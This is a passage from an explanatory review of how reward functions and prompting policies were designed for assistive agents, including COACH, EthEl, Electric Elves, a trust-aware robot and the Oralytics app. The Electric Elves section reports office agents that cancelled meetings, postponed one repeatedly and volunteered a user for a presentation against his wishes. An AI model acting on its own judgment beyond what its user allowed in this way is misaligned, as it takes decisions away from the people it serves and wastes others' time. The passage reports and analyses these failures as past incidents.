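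The critics can judge only what the videos show. Boger and colleagues chose only videos of three minutes or less, which would have excluded the slowest handwashes, where the choice between prompting and waiting matters most. The judgements also come from professional caregivers, who may tolerate more or fewer reminders than the person washing their hands. The plan doesn't seem to have replaced setting rewards by hand, since Hoey and colleagues were still doing that for COACH in 2009.

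### An engineer prices prompts against a reward of 15

*Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (Grześ, Hoey and colleagues, 2012) describes a method meant to let health professionals and relatives build prompting systems without knowing what a POMDP is. The designer uses web forms to fill a database with the steps of the task, what the person must remember or notice at each step, the sensors, the rewards and the penalty for each prompt. Software then generates the POMDP. A biomedical engineer described a factory assembly task this way in about six hours, whereas coding an earlier handwashing system by hand had taken more than six months.

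The paper follows one designer, "SC", as he builds a handwashing prompter. SC, whose initials match those of co-author Stephen Czarnuch, was an electrical engineer with no formal training in decision theory. He began by watching videos of caregivers helping people with dementia wash their hands. He was advised to give 15 points for finishing the task, an arbitrary figure since only the ratios between rewards matter. Intermediate goals could earn fewer points. Each prompt should deduct points, and prompts that help the person recognise an object should deduct more, because they are more invasive than prompts about what to do with it. SC gave 3 points for clean hands, and deducted 1 for a recognition prompt and 0.5 for any other.

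Taken at face value, these numbers make a finished handwash worth 15 recognition prompts or 30 of the others, while COACH's designers made it worth between 43 and 75 prompts. Clean hands earn a fifth as much as completion, whereas each of COACH's steps earned a hundredth. The two teams set very different tradeoffs even though they worked on the same task and both included Hoey and Mihailidis.

The rate that SC's planner used was probably different again. The paper lists values of around 350 for the planner's actions near the end of a handwash, which a single reward of 15 could not produce. They would make sense if the system collected its reward at every time step for as long as the hands stayed washed, because 15 + 3 = 18 points a step, with a discount factor of 0.95, adds up to 360. If so, a finished handwash was worth hundreds of prompts, and a 1 in 30 chance of finishing one step sooner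 would justify a prompt with a penalty of 0.5. Someone who had picked 15 and 0.5 to express a preference would have no easy way to notice that the planner was using a different rate.

In simulation, SC noticed that the system gave one more prompt after the person had finished. The system put the probability that the task was complete at 93 percent, and valued doing nothing at 350.349 and the prompt at 350.456. SC raised the cost of that prompt from 0.5 to 0.55, and the system no longer gave it. The increase was only about half the gap between the two values, so it presumably worked partly by raising the cost of later prompts too.

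In effect SC was criticising a policy, as the caregivers were meant to do. He chose 0.55 because it produced the behaviour he wanted, so it is hard to read the number as his estimate of how annoying the prompt is. In the model, "finishing" is a separate final step, added to mark the end of the task, and a person may need help to see that they can take it. The extra prompt was help with this artificial step. SC adjusted the penalty for reminders to cancel out this side effect of the model's structure.

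SC also tested the system at a real sink, playing a person with mild-to-moderate dementia. It told him he had finished, and told him again after he had walked away. Grześ and colleagues again suggest raising the cost of the prompt. But a cost that keeps the system quiet at one probability of completion may fail when a camera produces a different one, and raising it further makes the system less likely to prompt someone who is still at the sink, unsure whether they are done.

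The costs reflect SC's judgement, based on eight videos of six people. Grześ and colleagues allow the costs to vary between clients, since some people may dislike certain questions, but the client has no part in setting them. A deeper limit is that the psychological method behind the database assumes people fail to do the expected thing only because they lack some ability, such as recalling the step or recognising the tap, which leaves no room for refusal. The system would treat the woman in Toronto who told COACH that she didn't want any soap as having lost track of it, and would have a prompt for that. Tuning the costs cannot expose this omission, because the model classifies every refusal as a lapse.

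### Narrowing a weight without fixing it

Boutilier, one of COACH's designers, also studied how little a designer needs to know about the weights. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an MDP needs an exact reward for every state and action, when even one is hard to specify. People also tend to confuse the reward for a state with its value, which includes the rewards it leads to. For example, 15 points for a finished handwash can become 350 in the planner. Regan and Boutilier therefore start with a range for each reward and look for a policy that is safe across the whole range.

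Their measure of safety is *regret*. For a given reward function, a policy's regret is the score of the best possible policy minus its own score. Its maximum regret is the largest such loss for any reward function within the ranges. The *minimax regret* policy is the one whose maximum regret is smallest:

choose the policy π that minimises max over w of [ best score at w − score of π at w ]

Suppose a reminder agent earns 10 points for each completed task and loses *w* points for each prompt, and the designer knows only that *w* is between 0.1 and 1. Policy A completes 90 percent of tasks and uses six prompts per task. Policy B completes 70 percent and uses two.

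| Weight *w* | Score of A: 9 − 6*w* | Score of B: 7 − 2*w* | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

A could be up to 2 points worse than B, and B up to 1.6 points worse than A, so the agent should use B. If it may alternate at random, using A for 44 percent of tasks and B for the rest lowers the maximum average regret to 0.89. Regan and Boutilier's method includes such mixtures automatically.

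Asking whether *w* is above or below 0.5 removes all the regret, because B is best if it is above and A is best if it is below. The exact value of *w* isn't needed. This means asking the user whether they would put up with a prompt that raised the chance of finishing by five percentage points. Regan and Boutilier favour yes-or-no questions like this because answering them is easier than naming a number, though the user still needs a sense of how much five percentage points is.

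They also suggest showing people summaries of whole sequences of events. Here, the designer could ask a caregiver whether she would rather see nine handwashes in ten completed with six prompts each, or seven in ten with two prompts each. If she picks the second, *w* must be above 0.5. This is close to what caregivers are said to be good at, and it avoids confusing a reward with its long-term value. But complete policies are hard to compare when they differ in more than a couple of numbers.

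Most earlier work on planning with uncertain models used a more pessimistic criterion, *maximin*, which picks the policy with the best worst-case score. Since a larger penalty per prompt lowers every score, maximin's choice depends only on the highest possible *w*. Suppose the range is 0.1 to 0.8. At 0.8, B scores 5.4 and A scores 4.2, so maximin chooses B. Minimax regret chooses A, whose maximum regret is now 1.2, compared with 1.6 for B. With maximin, a designer who is very uncertain about how annoying prompts are would tend to get an agent that gives few of them.

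A weakness of minimax regret is that the ends of the range decide the outcome. In this example it prefers A whenever the lowest and highest possible values of *w* add up to less than 1, so lowering the upper limit from 1 to 0.8 changes the policy. The guarantee also holds only inside the range. If the limit is 0.8 and a user's true *w* is 1.5, that user's regret under policy A is 4 points, more than three times the guaranteed maximum. The designer has to guess the limits of the weight instead of the weight itself, and the procedure doesn't check them.

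### How many questions, and who answers them

When many rewards are unknown, the program has to choose which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier's method multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy, or its strongest rival, would collect that reward. It then asks whether the reward with the largest product is above the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range. For policies A and B, the midpoint is 0.55. An answer of "above" means B is the better choice, and "below" leaves A with a maximum regret of only 0.2.

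They tested this on 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the program found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100. By then the ranges still had 68 percent of their original total width, because the program had asked nothing about most rewards. A rival method that always halved the widest range cut the total width to 16 percent but reduced regret more slowly.

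In a second test, the program divided computing resources between two servers. That problem had 900 combinations of state and action, and the program asked about only 12 percent of them. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions.

A computer, not a person, answered all of these questions. It had the true reward function for each random MDP and never made a mistake. A hundred questions would be a lot for a busy caregiver, although COACH's published reward function contains only about half a dozen numbers. Regan and Boutilier's *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* later presented methods for rewards that are sums of separate terms, so a designer can ask about each term once instead of about every state. The agent can also discard some policies without asking anything. For example, a policy that completes 80 percent of tasks with five prompts scores below A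 or B at every value of *w*. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, also by Regan and Boutilier, points out that in larger problems so many policies survive this test that it saves little effort. Their method there adds and removes candidates as the answers come in.

Answering questions is a burden on the user. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) accounts for this by treating the interview as a POMDP. The hidden state is what the user wants, and the program can either ask another question, incurring a penalty, or stop and decide. It should stop when the next answer is likely to be worth less than the trouble of giving it.

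If every *w* between 0.1 and 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.55, and policy B has a better expected score than policy A, 5.9 against 5.7. If the agent could learn whether *w* is above or below 0.5, it would use A in 44 percent of cases and B in the rest, raising its expected score by 0.36 points per task to about 6.26. A question that annoys the user as much as an ordinary prompt lowers the score by 0.55 on average, so asking is worthwhile only if the agent will use the answer for at least two tasks. However, this calculation requires knowing how much the question annoys the user, which is nearly the same as the weight the agent is trying to learn.

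### Answers that are wrong or unstable

Suppose that *w* is really 0.9, but the user is having a good day and says it is below 0.5. The program picks A and computes a maximum regret of zero, although the true regret is 1.6. Regan and Boutilier left unreliable answers to future work. They do suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the true value is very close to the one in the question. This is reasonable if the user has thought about it and finds the two options equally good. But if the user is unsure because they have never lived with a talking reminder and cannot imagine it, the program would be using a precise estimate that their answer doesn't support.

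Experience probably matters a great deal when people are asked to judge a tradeoff. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, modelled users who find it easier to compare two situations if they have recently been in both. Their thermostat asks questions while it controls the house, so it can ask about a temperature the household has just felt. A reminder agent could likewise ask about a prompt soon after giving it. A person with memory problems might not be able to answer an hour later, and might answer differently the next day.

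Instead of asking hypothetical questions, a robot can infer its user's reward function during use. *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces* describes a robot that does this, using what it learned from earlier users as the starting point for each new one. This makes the first days easier for typical users, but someone with unusual wishes has to wait until the robot has seen enough to depart from the pattern.

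Even perfect answers about *w* cannot show that a weighted sum is the wrong kind of formula. Boutilier (2014) states in *CSC 2534 Lecture Slides* that a sum is appropriate only if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same chances for each objective taken separately. To test this, a designer can ask a caregiver to compare two gambles. In the first, half of all handwashes succeed after six prompts and the other half fail with no prompts. In the second, half succeed with no prompts and half fail after six. Both have a 50 percent success rate and an average of three prompts, so any weighted sum gives both a score of 5 − 3*w*. A caregiver who thinks it is especially bad to pester someone six times for nothing will prefer the first. She could still answer every question about *w*, and the program would settle on a value even though no value represents her view.

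### Ethicists judge cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, asked ethicists which of two actions was right in particular cases, rather than looking for weights, and had a program work out a rule from the answers. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) applies the idea to a system that reminds an older person to take medicine and can notify an overseer, usually a doctor, if the person refuses.

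EthEl has three duties: to see that the patient gets the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm that could come from missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons took this approach from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several "prima facie" duties, each binding unless another outweighs it. An action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* that, in their work on refusals of treatment, respect for autonomy never reached the most negative level because nobody would force a patient to accept treatment. Trying once more to change the patient's mind counts as a minimal violation. In a later version for a small humanoid robot, warning a patient scores −1 for autonomy and notifying the overseer scores −2.

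The program learns from the differences between two actions' scores. Suppose that notifying the doctor scores +1 for preventing harm and −2 for autonomy, while waiting scores −1 and 0. If the ethicists prefer notifying, the program subtracts the second pair from the first and records (+2, −2) as a justified choice. It records the reverse, (−2, +2), as an unjustified one. Using a technique called inductive logic programming, it starts with a rule that accepts every choice and adds minimum requirements until the rule rejects all the unjustified examples and still accepts all the justified ones. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe the result as a list of alternatives, each setting minimum differences for one or more duties. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the minimums in at least one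 alternative.

The Andersons reported in Scientific American that, under the rule their program produced, a robot should challenge a patient's refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare. Any preventable harm therefore justifies a challenge, but a lost benefit does so only if it is large.

To apply this over a day, EthEl needs the overseer to specify when the medicine is due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and how much benefit is at stake and for how long. It reminds the patient when the dose is due. If the patient puts it off, the levels for harm and lost benefit rise with time, and EthEl reminds the patient again once those levels justify another intrusion. It notifies the overseer only if the patient still refuses when harm or a considerable loss of benefit is near. For instance, if the harm level rose evenly from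 0 to 2 over four hours and the rule required a level of 1, EthEl would act after two hours. It would not notify the overseer if the patient refused a vitamin that does a little good and is harmless to miss.

### Why the rule is not a weighted sum

The clearest published illustration is the Andersons' rule for a car that can take over from its driver. Under one of the rule's alternatives, taking control is acceptable if it improves compliance with the speed limit by at least 1 and worsens the prevention of imminent harm by no more than 1. A gain of 1 on speed can therefore make up for a loss of 1 on harm prevention, but no alternative allows a gain of 4 on speed to make up for a loss of 2 on harm prevention. No single set of weights could produce both judgements, because the first requires speed to count at least as much as harm prevention and the second requires harm prevention to count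 more than twice as much as speed.

The ethicists' verdicts are consistent with a weighted sum. The driving rule came from six cases, and weights of 1 for avoiding collisions, 2 for staying in lane, 1 for the driver's autonomy, 1 for the speed limit and 2 for preventing imminent harm give the ethicists' answer in all six. The thresholds come from the type of rule the program was built to look for. The weighted sum and the threshold rule differ only in cases no ethicist has judged, and a robot would have to rely on one of them in those cases.

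The rule fails in some of those cases. Under it, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, regardless of its other effects, or if it does better at preventing imminent harm. If staying in lane means hitting a pedestrian, the rule ranks staying above swerving and also swerving above staying. These two duties did not conflict in any of the six cases. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything and expect further cases, which someone has to think of, to refine the rule.

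The program has one way to discover a missing objective. If the ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical numbers, it reports a contradiction and prompts them to state the difference. For example, two patients might refuse the same pill, and the ethicists might respect one refusal but challenge the other because that patient has been confused since morning. The numbers for benefit, harm and autonomy are the same, so the ethicists must add a new feature or use a finer scale for an existing one. SC's price adjustments and the questions about *w* have no comparable check. However, a conflicting verdict might just be a mistake, and the program would then prompt the ethicists to explain a difference that doesn't exist.

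The Andersons want machines to act only where ethicists agree, and argue that people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) later applied the method to a simulated and a real robot. Agreement among ethicists still doesn't account for individual patients' preferences. One person may want a reminder every ten minutes and another may find a second reminder insulting, but the rule treats them the same if their medical details match. The timing also depends heavily on the doctor's estimates. In the example above, if the doctor expected the full harm after eight hours instead of four, the call would come after four hours instead of two under the same rule.

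## Electric Elves: office agents that decided when to ask

When COACH or EthEl mistimes a prompt, it mainly affects the user, a caregiver or a doctor, but an office agent's mistake can waste the time of a roomful of people. Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, gave each member of a research group a software agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes the aim as helping with the dozens of everyday tasks that keep an organisation coordinated. A Friday could reschedule a meeting if its user was late, volunteer the user to present research, order lunch, and post the user's whereabouts on a web page.

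Friday's hardest and most frequent decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but asking interrupted her, and colleagues might wait in the meeting room until she answered. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) treats this as a problem of *adjustable autonomy*, in which an agent varies its own autonomy, or how much it decides for itself.

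### Two decision trees and a five-minute limit

The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning program, turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of tests. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether Friday should take it or ask the user.

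Early tests went well, but when the second tree led Friday to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues turned up for meetings and waited for word that never came. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone, and began running the system around the clock. Scerri and colleagues list four of the failures that followed. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

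Asking may have been the correct choice every time, since the user would have decided better. But if the user didn't answer within the time limit, the decision returned to Friday, even though the tree had learned that Friday should not make it. How often this happened depended on where the user was. On average, people took five minutes to answer a dialog box at their workstation and an hour to answer a message on a Palm handheld. If an answer is equally likely at every moment, as Scerri and colleagues assume, the chance of getting no answer within five minutes is 37 percent at a workstation and 92 percent on the handheld. People took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation, so for that question a five-minute limit was hardly different from not asking.

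Friday moved the meeting 50 times for a different reason. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule came from one user's preferences and lacked the objective of limiting the nuisance to everyone else. Scerri and colleagues think the trees might eventually have learned to balance such costs from a very large amount of data. But more answers from the same user would have helped only if that user had been thinking of the others.

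### Passing control back and forth

Horvitz's threshold rule compares acting with asking on the assumption that the user will reply promptly. Scerri and colleagues replaced this single choice with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a plan for who may decide, for how long, and what happens next. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for the agent deciding, and D for changing the arrangements with other people, usually by postponing the meeting. The old design with a time limit is H(5)A, in which Friday asks, waits five minutes and then acts.

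The value of a decision made at time *t* is

quality of the decision − cost of everyone waiting until *t*

and a postponement adds a cost of its own but slows the waiting cost. To score a strategy, the designer multiplies the value of an answer at each moment by the chance that it arrives then, and adds these up.

Suppose a user is still at her desk when a meeting is due to start. Her own decision about the meeting is worth 10 points, and Friday's is worth 4. Her colleagues' waiting subtracts 1 point for the first five minutes, 2 for the next five, 4 for the five after that, and so on. Postponing by 15 minutes subtracts 2 points but lets everyone go back to work, so no further waiting penalty builds up before the new time. These numbers are illustrative, and they treat any answer during a period as arriving at its end. Friday could then proceed as follows.

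1. It asks. There is a 63.2 percent chance of an answer within five minutes, worth 10 − 1 = 9.
2. If there is none, it postpones the meeting and leaves the question open. The chance that she answers during the extra 15 minutes, having missed the first five, is 35.0 percent overall, and the answer is worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7.
3. In the remaining 1.8 percent of cases Friday decides, which is worth 4 − 1 − 2 = 1.

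The expected value is 0.632 × 9 + 0.350 × 7 + 0.018 × 1, or about 8.2. The same calculation for other strategies, and for a user who has only her handheld, gives these values:

| Strategy | User at her desk | User on her handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 6.2 | falls without limit |
| Ask, act after five minutes | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Ask, postpone, keep asking, then act | 8.2 | 2.9 |

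On the handheld, the chance that the user still hasn't replied falls by only 8 percent every five minutes, while the penalty for waiting doubles. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern with their own estimates, in which the penalty stops growing at a deadline. For a small meeting and a user away from the department, acting at once scored 14.8 and asking before acting scored 31.4. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored about minus 60 million.

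The case for taking a decision back depends on the penalty for waiting growing faster over time. Suppose it rose by a steady 1 point every five minutes, and the user at her desk was as likely to answer in the next five minutes as in the last. If Friday was right to wait the first five minutes, it should then keep waiting indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They chose an exponential penalty for their worked model because long delays are much worse than short ones, but also because it simplified the mathematics. A designer who picks a curve for convenience may therefore be deciding whether the agent ever overrules a silent user.

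### What Friday's reward function counted

Scerri and colleagues wrote the decision for each meeting as an MDP with 2,800 states, so that Friday could choose among strategies as circumstances changed. The state included the time, the user's location, any answer from the user, and earlier postponements. Friday could ask, wait, postpone by various amounts, cancel, or announce that the user would or would not attend. It used the user's location as a proxy for when she would arrive and, unlike COACH, had no belief state for what she intended.

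| Reward term | What it depended on | Weight or value in use |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the user's decision | Whether she answered | Not stated |
| Cost of moving the meeting | Number of attendees, length of the delay, notice given, earlier moves | 2 |
| Cost of colleagues' waiting | How late the user would be | 1 |
| Value of the meeting | Whether it took place and whether the user attended | 0.25 for the meeting without her |
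| Cost of asking | The device, with a phone message costing more than a dialog box | Not stated |

A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, so no weight on colleagues' waiting could justify one. Scerri and colleagues describe no procedure for getting the other numbers from the people whose time was at stake. The 2 and the 1 each multiply a function that the paper describes only in words, so a reader can't use them to work out how many minutes of a colleague's time Friday would give up to avoid one question.

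The reward function treated any answer from the user as correct. If she said that a 15-minute delay was enough, Friday's planner planned as if she would arrive on time. It would therefore overestimate the value of asking an optimistic user who always needed another 15 minutes.

The researchers could not expect users to express what they knew as rewards and probabilities, so they gave them a tool for adding hard constraints. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would answer. The planner put these constraints ahead of every reward. Ten constraints, pooled from all the users, ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one test version. A rule of "always ask me" keeps the decision under the user's control, but if she overestimates how reliably she answers,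 her colleagues bear the consequences.

### Seven months in one office

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of these meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, including regular meetings cancelled for travel. The agents usually made at least half of the postponements without asking. People sent very few emails about delays because the agents announced the delays for them.

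None of the four documented failures happened again. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. There was no comparison group, and the evidence comes from one research group, which included all three authors. They also acknowledge that, because user feedback is subjective, it is hard to say whether Friday's decisions were optimal.

Some users began arriving at meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. This saved their colleagues' time, but it burdened the users in a way the reward function left out. Other users disliked having their location on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) later drew lessons from the project about privacy and social norms as well as adjustable autonomy. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures,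 files their article under personal assistants that failed to maintain social norms.

Fridays also ran auctions to find presenters for the group's research meetings, closing five of seven without human help. The MDP turned out to be unnecessary for this task because bids arrived in much the same pattern each time and the penalty for delay was always the same. Three lines of code that waited and then acted closed the auctions within hours of when the MDP did.

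### Changing the weights

Scerri and colleagues varied three weights one at a time, computed a new policy for each value and counted the states in which Friday would ask, postpone or announce something. Small changes made little difference near the values in use, but some altered the policy sharply elsewhere. The weight on the value of holding the meeting without the user had the least stable effects.

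Stability around the chosen weights doesn't show that they are right, since a policy can be just as stable around wrong ones. The count also treats all states alike, although Friday may visit some every day and others never.

As the penalty for moving a meeting rose, Friday asked the user more often at first, then less often. When the penalty is low, a wrong postponement does little harm, so Friday can decide alone. When it is very high, Friday should clearly leave the meeting where it is, and it more often announces that the user will not attend. Friday needs the user's judgement most when the penalty is between these extremes. Raising the weight on colleagues' waiting also made Friday ask more often and then less often, but at high weights it acted alone because it could not risk a slow reply.

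This makes complaints hard to interpret. If a user says that Friday asks too many questions, a designer could reduce the questions by raising the penalty for moving a meeting, which would have Friday declare people absent, or by lowering it, which would have Friday postpone freely. The user who complained may have no view on which her colleagues would prefer.

Friday also asked less often when it expected a slow answer, and stopped asking altogether when the expected wait was long enough. This makes sense for the people in the meeting room, but it means that the people who are busiest or think longest before replying have the least say in what their agents do.

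### Errors removed and judgements moved

The explicit model dealt with each documented failure. A large penalty for mistaken cancellations made Friday ask before cancelling. A penalty that rose with each postponement made one long delay better than many short ones. When Friday's judgement was poor and the user had not answered, it could allow more time for a reply instead of guessing after five minutes.

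The designers now had to decide how much a colleague's wait mattered compared with an interruption to the user, and how much less a meeting was worth without a particular person. Putting these judgments into the reward function was an improvement, because the learned trees had left them out. But the colleagues who waited still had no say in these judgments.

Scerri and colleagues list Friday's strategy for six combinations of meeting and location. In four of them, Friday postponed the meeting twice before asking its user anything. They explain that postponing gave Friday time to become less uncertain. They set these opening postponements aside when comparing the strategies with their simpler mathematical model, and find a nearly exact match. The other people invited may have noticed the postponements more than anything else Friday did.

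### When a request changes the person's trust

In Friday's model, asking a question takes up the user's time and attention but doesn't change their attitude to the agent. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) uses a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's trust, either high or low, which a request for help can change. A simulated robot takes objects from grocery shelves while a person supervises. On each trial, the robot either tries alone, in which case the supervisor may interrupt and take over, or asks the supervisor to steer its arm with a joystick.

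| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot tries alone and succeeds | +3 |
| The robot asks for help | +1 |
| The supervisor interrupts | 0 |
| The robot tries alone and fails | −4 |

Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 39 students and used data from 33, who each completed 71 trials. The robot succeeded on 97 percent of the easy trials it attempted and 75 percent of the hard ones, which had obstacles in the way. From the students' behaviour, they estimated that a supervisor with high trust would let the robot try a hard trial 94 percent of the time, and one with low trust 43 percent. When the robot asked for help on a hard trial, low trust became high trust with an estimated probability of 0.13, but the uncertainty is 0.17, so the effect may not exist. A successful attempt at a hard trial restored trust with a probability of 0.64, though this estimate is also uncertain.

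The resulting policy never asks on easy trials. On hard trials it asks unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. Considering only the current trial gives almost the same threshold. An attempt without interruption is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, and a request is worth 1, so asking is better when the chance of being allowed to try is below 0.8. With the estimates above, that chance reaches 0.8 when the probability of high trust is 0.73. Looking ahead to how a request affects future trust seems to have changed the policy very little, and the robot mostly uses its trust estimate to predict interruptions.

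In a second experiment with 18 usable participants, this policy had a median score of 84 over 40 trials, against 69 for a robot that ignored trust and never asked. Average trust on a questionnaire afterwards was also higher, at 50.7 against 44.9. The comparison robot never asked because, averaged over all supervisors, attempting a hard trial was worth 1.02 points and a request was worth 1. The experiment shows an advantage over never asking, but the comparison robot would have asked on every hard trial if the designers had set the reward for a request at 1.05.

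The supervisor here always responds to a request, so Friday's main difficulty is absent. Mangalindan and colleagues excluded participants from both experiments for problems such as inattention, constantly checking their phones or failing to follow basic instructions, but an office agent would have to work with such people.

This design does not reward trust directly. Trust matters because a trusting supervisor interrupts less, and in the model, the attempts she allows are no more likely to succeed than those she stops. But the researchers wanted supervisors to interrupt only when they expected a failure. If a supervisor can recognise a coming failure, her interruption saves 4 points, and a robot she trusts may lose some of that protection.

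## Oralytics: a burden penalty in a toothbrushing app

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, about an hour before the user usually brushes, the app either sends a prompt or stays silent. An electric toothbrush with sensors then records the brushing. The prompts offer a chance to win a gift for oneself or for a favourite charity, give feedback on past brushing, or explain something about dental health, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*. Researchers at Harvard, UCLA and the University of Michigan built the learning algorithm and published its reward function with their reasons for choosing the weights.

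Like a robot's request for help, a prompt can change how the person reacts later. The designers worried mainly about *habituation*, in which people respond less to prompts as they receive more of them. A prompt tonight might add ten seconds of brushing but make next week's prompts less effective. The designers put this risk into the reward function because the algorithm they chose does not otherwise account for effects beyond the next brushing session.

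### Why the algorithm looks only one step ahead

The algorithm is a *contextual bandit*, which *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines as an MDP that lasts a single step. Such an agent chooses each action as if it had no effect on the situations the agent will face later.

In *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept that a full MDP may suit the problem better, since prompts probably affect later behaviour. They decided against it because the algorithm makes only 140 decisions per participant, two a day for 70 days, and brushing is very erratic. In ROBAS 3, an earlier study without prompts, people skipped 53 percent of their brushing sessions. An MDP algorithm would have to estimate from such data how each prompt changes a person's future state, and bad estimates could lead to worse choices than ignoring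 the future. The algorithm also had to run for months without repairs, because changing it during a clinical trial could have invalidated the results.

The designers kept the model of the immediate reward simple too. It estimates the benefit of a prompt as a weighted sum of the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompting, and whether the person opened the app the day before, plus a constant. The coefficients are the same for all participants, so two people with the same recent history have the same chance of receiving a prompt, even if they feel differently about prompts.

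### Seconds of brushing minus a penalty

The reward for each decision is

R = Q − C

where Q measures brushing and C is the penalty for burden. Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2023), define Q as the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, with a maximum of 180 so that the algorithm has no reason to encourage over-brushing. Someone who brushes for 140 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 120, and a missed session scores 0. The app promotes brushing all four quarters of the mouth, but Q ignores this because the sensors could not record it reliably. Two minutes spent on the front teeth alone can earn full credit for two minutes.

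C is zero if the app stays silent. If it sends a prompt,

C = ξ₁ (if recent brushing is above 111 and recent prompting is above 0.5) + ξ₂ (if recent prompting is above 0.8)

Recent brushing is a weighted average of Q over the last 14 sessions, and recent prompting is the weighted share of the last 14 decisions that led to a prompt. In both, the weights fall from 11 percent for the most recent to 4 percent for the oldest. The ξ₁ term reflects the designers' belief that people who already brush well are more easily annoyed, while the ξ₂ term applies to everyone.

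In 2023 the designers planned to set both weights to 100, but the algorithm used in the trial set ξ₁ to 80 and ξ₂ to 40.

| User | Recent brushing | Recent prompting | Planned penalty | Deployed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good brusher | 130 | 0.6 | 100 | 80 |
| Good brusher | 130 | 0.85 | 200 | 120 |
| Poor brusher | 40 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor brusher | 40 | 0.85 | 100 | 40 |

Suppose a prompt would add 10 seconds to either user's next session. With recent prompting at 0.6 and the deployed weights, the reward for the good brusher is 140 − 80 = 60 with a prompt and 130 without one. For the poor brusher, it is 50 with a prompt and 40 without one, so the algorithm should prompt only the poor brusher. If recent prompting rises to 0.85, the reward for prompting the poor brusher falls to 10, so the algorithm should prompt neither user.

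The penalty can lapse quickly. Someone who has received every prompt for a week has a recent-prompting score of 1.0, and two decisions not to prompt lower it to 0.79, below the higher threshold. Getting below 0.5 takes six such decisions, or three days. One missed session can also lift the penalty for good brushers. If someone always brushes for exactly two minutes and then misses a session, their recent average falls to 107 seconds, below the threshold of 111, and the app can prompt them without that penalty for the next three days. The threshold is the median brushing time in ROBAS 2, a study of 32 people, so it is weak evidence of when people start to find prompts annoying.

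### How close the penalty comes to a ban

With the planned weights, prompting a good brusher who had already received many prompts would have incurred a penalty of 200, more than the highest possible Q of 180. Even a prompt that turned a certain missed session into a perfect one would have given a reward of 180 − 200 = −20, compared with 0 for no prompt, so an agent that maximised this reward exactly would never have sent it. With the deployed maximum penalty of 120, such an agent would send a prompt only if it raised the expected score by more than 120 seconds, for instance by raising the chance of a perfect session by more than two-thirds.

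Real prompts are unlikely to do that. Trella and colleagues tested with simulated users whose responses were based on effects that experts considered realistic, and a prompt added 8 to 19 seconds on average. If an agent expects a gain of that size, penalties of 40 and 100 both rule out the prompt. For such an agent, the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 matter much more than the weights, and the penalty works much like a budget.

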